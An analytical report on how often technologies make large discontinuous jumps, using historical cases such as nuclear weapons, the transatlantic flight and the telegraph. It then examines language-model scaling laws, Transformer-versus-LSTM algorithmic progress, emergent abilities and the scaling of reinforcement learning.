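Jumps were also much more common in measures of product features than in measures of product performance. AI Impacts defined features as things that are good to have but not the main point of a product, such as a ship's size. Performance measures come close to the product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day. The 16 product features had 73 of the 88 jumps, while the six performance measures had two, neither as large as 100 years. People probably work harder at improving what they care about most, and so take more of the small steps along the way.

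Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace called a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching". The other trend includes AlexNet, the network Hinton and two students used to revive backpropagation for image recognition in 2012. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier results in its competition.

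AlexNet's result says less than it seems to, because the earlier trend was two years old and steep. The winning entries mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At 2.4 points a year, AlexNet would have needed an error rate below zero to be more than ten years ahead. (The group also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, on which a ten-year jump was at least possible.)

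The faster a field is already improving, the larger an advance must be to put it many years ahead of its trend. At the old growth rate of explosives, a doubling in strength would have counted as about 600 years of progress. A measure that already doubles every two years would have to improve 32-fold at once to be ten years ahead, and about a quadrillion-fold to be 100 years ahead. So the absence of large jumps in AI is partly due to how quickly AI was already improving.

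### How many of the ten events used old techniques?

One of Grace's unanswered questions was whether jumps come more from new insights than from "turning known cranks of progress". The sorting in this table is this report's attempt at an answer, not the group's.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years | What produced it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive strength per kilogram | about 6,800 | Newly discovered effect |
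| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | Newly discovered effect |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | Known techniques, built larger |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | Known techniques, built larger |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of any man-made object | 227 | Known techniques, built larger |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | about 130 | Known techniques, built larger |
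| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Known techniques, passing a threshold |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Known techniques, passing a threshold |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Known techniques, passing a threshold |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 | Known techniques, passing a threshold |

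Several of these are arguable. Although YBa2Cu3O7 might look like an old effect in a new material, because physicists had known about superconductivity since 1911, it grew out of a discovery made only a year earlier, in 1986. That discovery was that ceramics made of copper and oxygen could superconduct above about 30 kelvin, which physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the *Great Eastern* was the first ship with a double-skinned hull and one of the earlier ones with an iron hull and a screw propeller. Iron mattered because wooden warships of the time were already straining under their own length. But iron ships already existed, and the largest ship in the world three years earlier, also iron, was hardly bigger than the largest warships. Brunel's decision to build a ship several times larger seems to explain most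 of the jump.

Othmar Ammann designed the George Washington Bridge using a then-unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck would steady it. He made the deck 12 feet thick, about 1/350 of the bridge's length, when 1/60 was usual. That was new engineering, but suspension bridges were old and the theory concerned forces that engineers already knew. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, is a simpler case. Astronautix's *Paris Gun* describes a 34-metre barrel and a 180-kilogram powder charge that threw a shell 40 kilometres up.

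The second telegraph cable was about twice as heavy as the first and much faster, so it could be grouped with the technologies that improved by being built larger. It is classed here as a threshold case because the first cable had failed after a month, and messages could cross the ocean no faster than a ship until another cable spanned it.

Others have come closest to the opposite answer on the 1919 transatlantic flight. AI Impacts called it a relatively fundamental change in how people crossed the ocean, and took it as support for the idea that jumps are associated with more fundamental progress. Flying was a new way to cross the Atlantic, but aeroplanes were 16 years old by then, and Alcock and Brown made the crossing in a modified wartime bomber.

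On this sorting, eight of the ten events needed no newly discovered effect. Nearly all technologies use old techniques, so this doesn't show that old techniques are especially likely to produce jumps. At most about one patent in 600 since the late nineteenth century introduced a new function. If new effects are anywhere near as rare among technologies in general, two in ten is a very large share, and a new effect is a strong sign that a jump is possible. The absence of one is only weak evidence against a jump. A forecaster who gave a technology a 1% chance of a large jump, and then learned that it used no new effect, should lower that to about 0.8%, or 0.6% if the bridge and the pyramid are counted as needing new effects. These numbers are rough because they rest on ten events, but the absence of a new effect comes nowhere near ruling out a jump.

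### How steady progress turns into a jump

The threshold cases are the most useful to a forecaster, because each of them was partly visible in advance.

Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919. The record for passenger liners rose from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, which is about what the record liner averaged in 1909. Grace points out that if it could somehow have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. (Even that is generous, since it sets a momentary top speed against an average over thousands of miles.)

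The first planes could not cross the Atlantic. They flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Engineers improved range and speed together over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until June 1919, when range was just enough for a crossing. Alcock and Brown took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, four times the speed of the best liner. The extra 80 knots equaled 361 years of progress in liners. Subtracting the ten years since the last record gives the 351 in the table.

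The jump would have been smaller if the ocean had been narrower, even with the same planes. On these figures, planes gained nearly 6 miles an hour each year and liners about a quarter of a mile an hour, so each year that planes lacked the range to cross added roughly 20 years of liner progress to the jump.

The missile is a purer case because physics ties its range to its speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight and travels like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees at speed *v* lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 2,600 kilometres, about the shortest distance across the Atlantic, *v* must be around 5,000 metres per second. The horizontal part of that speed is about 7,000 knots.

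The fastest aircraft in the military record before the missile, a Lockheed Constellation in 1945, averaged 288 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that a missile in 1957 would have had to fly slower than 2,314 knots to be less than 100 years ahead of the previous trend. At that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres of its launch site, so any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean in 1957 was bound to be a large jump. The Soviet R-7, first tested successfully that August, flew at about 10,000 knots and cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

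Grace notes that the jump was not inevitable. It would not have happened if aircraft had got faster sooner, or if rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft. But rockets were improving faster, and the speed they needed to make the crossing could be calculated with a textbook physics formula. Someone watching both trends could have forecast that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets reached that speed. To do the same for another technology, a forecaster needs the record of the established method, the separate record of the challenger, and the minimum performance the challenger needs before it can be used. The combined record, which most people watch, is less informative than any of these because the challenger doesn't appear in it until it overtakes the established method.

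A single trend can jump several times. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* tracks the record for the fastest journey around the world, which passed from sailing expeditions to liners and trains, then to aircraft, and in 1961 to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft. Nobody could have predicted the later records from improvements in ships. Steady improvement in language models might also show up as a jump in a test score if the test gives credit only for answers that are right in every step.

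The telegraph shows a limit to this kind of foresight. Telegraphs already worked on land, and anyone could see that a working transatlantic cable would be faster than a ship, which took over a week. But nobody could tell from a trend when someone would pay for one. After the first cable failed in 1858, the public lost confidence, and its promoter Cyrus Field could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. That cable snapped in mid-ocean in 1865, and the next one worked. All of these explanations were also made after the event. Nobody seems to have counted the challengers that were gaining on an established method but never reached the minimum, and a forecaster using this approach would raise some false alarms.

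### Jumps and faster growth

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, a change in growth rate coincided with a jump. After YBa2Cu3O7, the record superconducting temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Flight speed records rose by 16 miles an hour a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, made a 19-year jump. After that, they rose by 129 miles an hour a year. Grace concludes that someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

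The link between jumps and changes in growth rate is partly a result of the method. When a trend gets steeper, the researchers switch to the new rate only at its third point, so they measure the first points against the old, slower rate. Steady growth at the new rate can therefore count as a jump. The new rate for superconductors was about 14 times the old one, so a single ordinary year of the new trend would have counted as a 13-year jump.

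Progress after the ten large jumps varied, roughly according to how each jump came about. Superconducting temperatures reached about 125 kelvin by 1988, and ocean crossing speeds rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 288 in 1945 and 1,035 with Concorde in 1973. But no ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, and no man-made object went higher than the Paris Gun's shells until a German V-2 rocket in 1942. Four more record-breaking pyramids followed Djoser's within about a century, reaching 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. These are very few cases, but they suggest that a jump achieved by building an old technology bigger is a poor reason to expect further rapid progress.

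### Famous inventions without a jump

Most of the inventions people would name first are not on the list of ten. Penicillin is the most surprising absence. AI Impacts looked at syphilis, an important early use of the drug, and found no jump of more than ten years in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but the fastest fall came slightly before its wide use. The drug it replaced was already effective enough that people had called it a "magic bullet". On a tentative reading of the medical literature, penicillin was not much more effective than that drug in patients who completed either treatment. But it was far less unpleasant, so more people probably took it.

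That is only one disease. Penicillin may well have caused a jump in survival from infections that had no good treatment before, but the group did not measure survival from those infections.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which removed seeds from cotton, appears to have raised output per worker by the equivalent of 10 to 25 years of earlier progress, though the data are poor. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have made far larger jumps, but the records of earlier machines may be lost. American cotton production followed the same steep trend before and after Whitney's gin. Even the printing press is an unclear case, because Western Europe's book output jumped around 1500 but had made jumps of similar size in other centuries. The clearer change was that output began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104.

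These inventions were still important, so even a correct forecast of "no jump" would not have meant their effects would be small.

### The curve, the measure and the money

The *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13 when the earlier trend is fitted with a hyperbola. For British warships, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in nearly a straight line that reaches zero in about 1869, which implies ships of unlimited size by that year. Since the *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, it could not have been more than about 11 years early on this trend, however large it was. The small figure is therefore no more trustworthy than the large one. Sempere avoided extrapolating by measuring how long other passenger ships took to match its length, which was 41 years, but this can only be known in hindsight.

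The flight has the same problem on a smaller scale. With an exponential fitted to the liner records, the 351 years become about 100.

Whether a technology shows a jump can depend on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports an enormous jump in explosive strength per kilogram, but also that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same force, though the evidence on cost is weak. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was a jump in speed only for short messages. A ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The Paris Gun's jump in altitude disappears if only altitudes reached by people count, as in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022). The only robust jump on that measure since 1800 is Gagarin's flight, which equalled 23 years of progress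 at the earlier rate.

With enough measures to choose from, someone can make almost any invention look smooth or sudden. I think looking for discontinuities is still meaningful, but forecasters have to settle on a measure first. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests looking for measures that don't change abruptly, since those are the easiest to forecast, but they may not be the ones that matter. A general in 1940 with a perfect forecast of the cost of explosives would not have learned from it that one aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city.

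Some jumps are also better explained by a sudden increase in spending than by any technical advance. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Grace suspects that armies could have built something like the Paris Gun for some time but had not thought it worth the money. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could only hit a target the size of a city, but Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* was partly a bad investment. In these cases the earlier trend reflected what people had been willing to pay for, which was well short of what they could have built.

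That makes the records weaker evidence about technique, since a jump in spending looks the same on the graph as a jump in knowledge. It also counts against the premise that people have already got most of what they can out of old techniques, because the altitude artillery had reached by 1914 did not show how high it could reach if a government cared enough.

### Sempere's estimate of how common jumps are

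The AI Impacts trends can't show how often jumps happen in ordinary technologies, so Nuño Sempere chose technologies in a different way. Sempere took 50 from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. The answer was yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big, equivalent to 24% of the sample.

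This method includes technologies for which nobody has good figures, but it relies on one person's judgment, and Sempere thought that someone already interested in jumps might see too many. "Big" was also a looser standard than AI Impacts' "large and robust". Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would meet the stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, against 32% for the AI Impacts trends. The guess has a little support, because AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of the eight technologies that both investigations covered. The 8% rate is also consistent with 32% being an upper limit.

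To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and found an average wait of 88 years before the first big jump. That suggests roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that has a jump at some point, and about 0.1% for one picked at random. The AI Impacts figure is also about 0.1% a year, although its trends were picked for their jumps and should show a higher rate. This is probably because some of them run back thousands of years, through long periods with hardly any progress or data. Most of the jumps on both lists came after 1800.

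At 0.1% a year, a given technology has about a 1% chance of a large robust jump in the next decade. How far that applies to AI depends on whether AI is one technology or a field containing many. A broad field such as robotics has more places for a jump to occur, though a jump in one part may matter little to the rest. Sempere estimated about a 30% chance of a large robust jump in AI at some point, and about a 2% chance each year if there was to be one. These estimates came more from forecasting experience than from calculation.

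## Scaling experiments on language models

Nobody can rerun the history of ships or explosives, so the record of past jumps shows only how often they happened. Researchers can test language models more directly by training the same method at many sizes and measuring the effect of each increase in compute. They usually measure the loss, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that comes next. As compute grows, the loss falls along a smooth curve, and a formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law.

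### How a tie turns into a large gap

A common form of the law is a power law:

*L* = *E* + *a*/*C*^α

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining term, *a*/*C*^α, is the reducible loss, and the exponent α determines how fast it falls as compute grows.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this law to the Transformer and to the LSTM (long short-term memory), the 1997 recurrent network that the Transformer replaced. The exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, a small difference that has a large effect on compute. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM.

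Suppose a Transformer and an LSTM with these exponents tie in a small test at equal compute, and a laboratory then gives the Transformer *k* times as much compute. Its reducible loss falls by a factor of *k*^0.093. To match that, the LSTM needs *k*^(0.093/0.067), or *k*^1.39, times as much compute as in the test, which is *k*^0.39 times as much as the Transformer uses.

| Transformer's compute, relative to the tie | How many times more the LSTM needs |
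| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 210 |

A method can even lose the small test and win with more compute. If the method with the steeper curve needed twice as much compute as its rival in the test, it would catch up at about six times the test's compute, and researchers who stopped at the test would have dropped the better method.

### Scaling laws from 2019 to 2022

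In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods able to use more and more compute had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. A year later Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. OpenAI then released GPT-3, which had nearly the same network architecture as GPT-2 from 2019 but about 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead of 1.5 billion. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared GPT-3 with a Transformer from 2018 and attributed about 93% of the improvement to more parameters and data, and the rest to better methods.

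Kaplan's team also proposed a rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. With ten times the compute, the rule made the model 5.4 times larger and gave it only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and text should grow roughly in step, by about three times each. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models that Kaplan's team had tested, and partly to how the team counted parameters and set up training. The mistake wasted little compute at the scale of those tests but much more at larger scales. By a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, following the older rule takes about 1.2 times the necessary compute for a model trained with 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²², and 18 times at 10²⁴.

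### Taking the newer parts out

Researchers usually measure a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Most studies give one number per method, but Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a function of compute, so the same method could have a gain of 8 at one scale and 80 at another.

The first experiments used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each experiment replaced one modern component with an alternative, usually an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

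| Modern choice | Gain over the alternative |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling each layer's input, where the original Transformer rescaled its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the weights, over plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates for four components predicted that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as a "retro" version with those components put back to something like their 2017 state, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Against an LSTM, its advantage was 7.9 times, where multiplication predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T, so swapping single parts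 exaggerates what each one contributed.

The tested innovations together produced a gain of less than 10 times at this scale. Adding published estimates for three untested innovations (mixture-of-experts networks, better data and better ways of splitting text into fragments) brings the total to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated the whole gain at 22,000 times.

### LSTMs against Transformers

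To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that laboratories were using in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

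The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the post-2017 components changed the exponent little. Plain gradient descent also scaled about as well as AdamW, though its runs were less stable.

A 77-fold gain is modest when measured in years of earlier progress, as in the historical studies. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the gain equals about three years of growth, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required before recording a jump. The Transformer's larger effect was on the growth rate, since each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19% of the reducible loss, compared with 14% for the LSTM.

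### Where the 88% comes from

Gundlach and colleagues then estimated that, at the compute of a notable model in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10²² operations), the total gain over the LSTM was about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, they split the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm |
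| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The gains from the first two changes grow with compute, and together they account for the 88%. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same innovations would give about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law delivers over ten years.

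If this is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas was the 2017 Transformer architecture giving larger gains each year as compute budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a fixed twofold gain. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend would mistake the growing advantage of one architecture for a series of new inventions.

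Some economists have already accepted the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it conclusive that progress in methods has favoured large scale, and includes an extreme model in which better methods stop helping once compute stops growing. The evidence is probably conclusive about the direction of the effect, but not about its size.

### How far the experiments can carry the conclusion

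The largest models in the scaling experiments used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents have large effects over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version of their work gave a total of 6,930 times, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in all the sensitivity tests, so their 88% share is more robust than the total of 3,360 times. However, it is a share of only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, which exclude data and text-splitting.

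The LSTM baseline is open to question too. It had a single layer, but a two-layer version did worse at every size tested. Tuning is a bigger worry, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Poor tuning can make a method look worse than it is. For example, plain gradient descent had a reputation for being much worse than AdamW at training Transformers until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap by choosing better settings.

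*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) provides a check at much larger scale. The xLSTM is a modernised LSTM developed by a team that includes Sepp Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor. The team trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² operations. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than a standard Transformer at every level of compute. A Transformer compares each word with every earlier one, so its attention computation grows with the square of the text's length, while the xLSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length. An xLSTM can therefore be larger for the same compute. The team was testing its own design, and it counted arithmetic operations rather than time or money.

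The two studies don't contradict each other. The xLSTM uses redesigned memory cells that can process a text in parallel, so its results don't show that the 1997 network scales well. But both networks are built on the old idea of recurrence, so recurrence evidently isn't what made the LSTM scale badly.

### Rival estimates

Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law to published results for 231 language models, adding a term that made each unit of compute more effective every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. They cautioned that they had not directly observed a gain that large and that some innovations might not help at small scale.

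Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods use less data, a fit to published models will understate what data contributes and overstate progress over time. Controlled experiments had put the exponent on data at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave 0.04. Whitfill's first guess was that this fit overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. A rate nine times lower would reduce the whole estimate from 22,000 to about 3, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues measured even on tiny models, so the bias is probably real but smaller than that. Whitfill also acknowledged that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and that the bias could run the other way.

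Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already suggested that the Transformer's advantage depends on compute. They estimated its gain from training costs in the original Transformer paper, which gives four figures to compare:

| Who estimated the Transformer's gain | How | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Fit to published models | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) |
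| Sanderson and colleagues | Training costs of rival translation systems | 20 to 50 |
| Hernandez and Brown (2020), as Ho and colleagues report | Compute to match a 2014 translation system | 61 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Scaling experiments, at 2017 compute | about 77 |

These estimates disagree less than they seem to. The top three each give a single number for a gain that probably changes with scale, and the interval from Ho and colleagues covers most of the range below 50.

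Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters. Two changes to the attention mechanism made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52 (where 1 means no change), but were close to neutral in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. They took this as evidence of scale dependence. However, the gains from changes they had classed as independent of scale also moved toward 1 in the larger model. One fell from 1.84 to 1.42 and another from 1.87 to 1.35. With only two model sizes, and training runs that stopped at about a twelfth of the usual length, it is hard to tell a real trend from differences that shrink when the model is larger.

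Other records have a similar problem. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates a halving time for image recognition of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%. For newer language models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives widely varying estimates, and its data cover too few sizes to test scale dependence.

### Methods that trade places

In a mixture-of-experts network, each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. The idea dates from 1991. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a fixed gain of 2 times, based on earlier comparisons. But *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage grew as a power law in compute across more than 300 trained models, and its predicted gain of more than 7 times was confirmed in a model with 17.5 billion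 parameters. If 7 is the right figure for 2023 compute, scale-dependent changes account for about 97% of the reconstructed total, not 88%.

Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web and train on the part that looks best. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on a sample of about 670 million tokens (words or fragments of words) with training on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1%. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training. Large models even gained from extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because the words in a document still show which topics go together.

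The filters look good partly because researchers test them with modest compute. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text might become the best choice for the whole web collection at around 10³⁰ operations. They extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection of 240 trillion. They also measured the best loss each dataset could reach regardless of how much compute that took, whereas developers train models with limited compute.

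### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Although loss falls smoothly as models grow, some abilities seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better, and they called these abilities emergent. According to *Emergence* (2025), they borrowed the idea from physics, where a change in quantity can produce a change in kind. If abilities do emerge this way, forecasters can't predict them from smaller models' scores.

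Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness could come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score, such as exact match, can jump while the probability the model gives to the right answer rises smoothly.

When a problem has ten steps and any wrong step makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is the per-step accuracy raised to the tenth power, assuming the steps succeed independently.

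| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Per-step accuracy rises by about a quarter from top to bottom, while the share of correct answers rises more than eightfold. Longer tasks require even higher per-step accuracy. At 0.99, a model would complete a hundred-step task correctly only 37% of the time.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how 19 models scored on a set of multi-step problems. Those trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored near zero, and above that scores rose sharply. A straight line fitted to the smaller models correctly predicted how the five best would do on every step except the last, which in one part of the test was a simple division. Errors that build up across the steps probably explain the miss on the last one, since division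 is hardly a new ability for a large model.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a jump in a score need not mean a jump inside the model. But an answer with nine of its ten steps correct is of little use to an engineer who needs the whole answer, so the jump in usefulness is real, as it was when aeroplanes gained the range to cross the Atlantic. Per-step accuracy can give forecasters early warning of such a jump if someone knows which steps a task requires and measures them. The table was calculated as if steps were independent, so it can understate how well models do when they check and correct their own work.

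Loss also doesn't fully predict a model's abilities. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), some researchers have proposed calling an ability emergent if it appears only in models below a certain loss, rather than above a certain size. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models with the same perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) and very different abilities on tasks unlike their training data.

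The best recent evidence favours predictability, except in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that a given amount of pre-training compute could be expected to yield on each of six benchmarks. (Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) The paper fits curves to earlier models and checks them on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models that scored within the predicted limit differed from the expected share by less than two percentage points. In mathematics, the attainable score kept rising at the same compute. One plausible reason is the new use of reinforcement learning after pre-training.

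### Reinforcement learning at new scale

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. One of its basic methods, the policy gradient, dates from 1992, when Ronald Williams, who had co-written the 1986 backpropagation paper, described it for neural networks. In its current use, a language model tries a problem several times, a computer can check the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

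Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose the model gets 16 attempts at each problem, a common number. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, all 16 attempts fail 98% of the time, and training has no success to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in ten tries, at least one attempt succeeds 81% of the time. So this old technique was plausibly missing a capable pre-trained model, which took cheap compute to build. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar argument, but finds no conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning depends on scale in the way the Transformer does.

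Use of the technique grew very quickly. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3. They also spent over 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors to find out how the gains scale. The curve that fitted best was not a power law but an S-shape with a ceiling:

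*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of problems solved after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share solved before. *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and closely predicted the next 50,000.

Their recipe combined only existing methods, yet it reached a higher performance ceiling than four widely used recipes. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones. Many supposedly important choices changed only the speed of learning, but using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecaster could not have predicted these results from the age of the methods.

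### Diminishing returns

Power laws already imply diminishing returns, and ceilings imply more severe ones. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that, for OpenAI's reasoning models, matching the gain from letting a model do 100 times as much computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. The early gains took little compute because reinforcement learning started from such a low base. DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training. Multiplying that by about 27 would have made the two stages equal, so a 10,000-fold increase would have far exceeded the compute used for pre-training. Ord concluded that progress from scaling up compute would be slower than many people expected.

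Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* objected that the data were thin, that the technique had probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, and that reinforcement learning can enable some tasks that no amount of extra computation per answer would. Progress in the year after Ord's essay supports part of that objection, since models went on to do day-long programming jobs and prove old conjectures. This doesn't refute the 10,000-to-100 comparison, because laboratories also improved their methods and let models think for longer. Total training compute is not a reliable guide to performance either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but did better on a range of tests.

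Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new reasoning or makes existing reasoning more likely. If it does the second, its gains would be limited by what the pre-trained model can already do. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on mathematics problems and compared them with the originals. The most common result was that a trained model solved more problems on the first try but fewer within 1,024 tries. On a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model almost never succeeded, training raised both figures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024.

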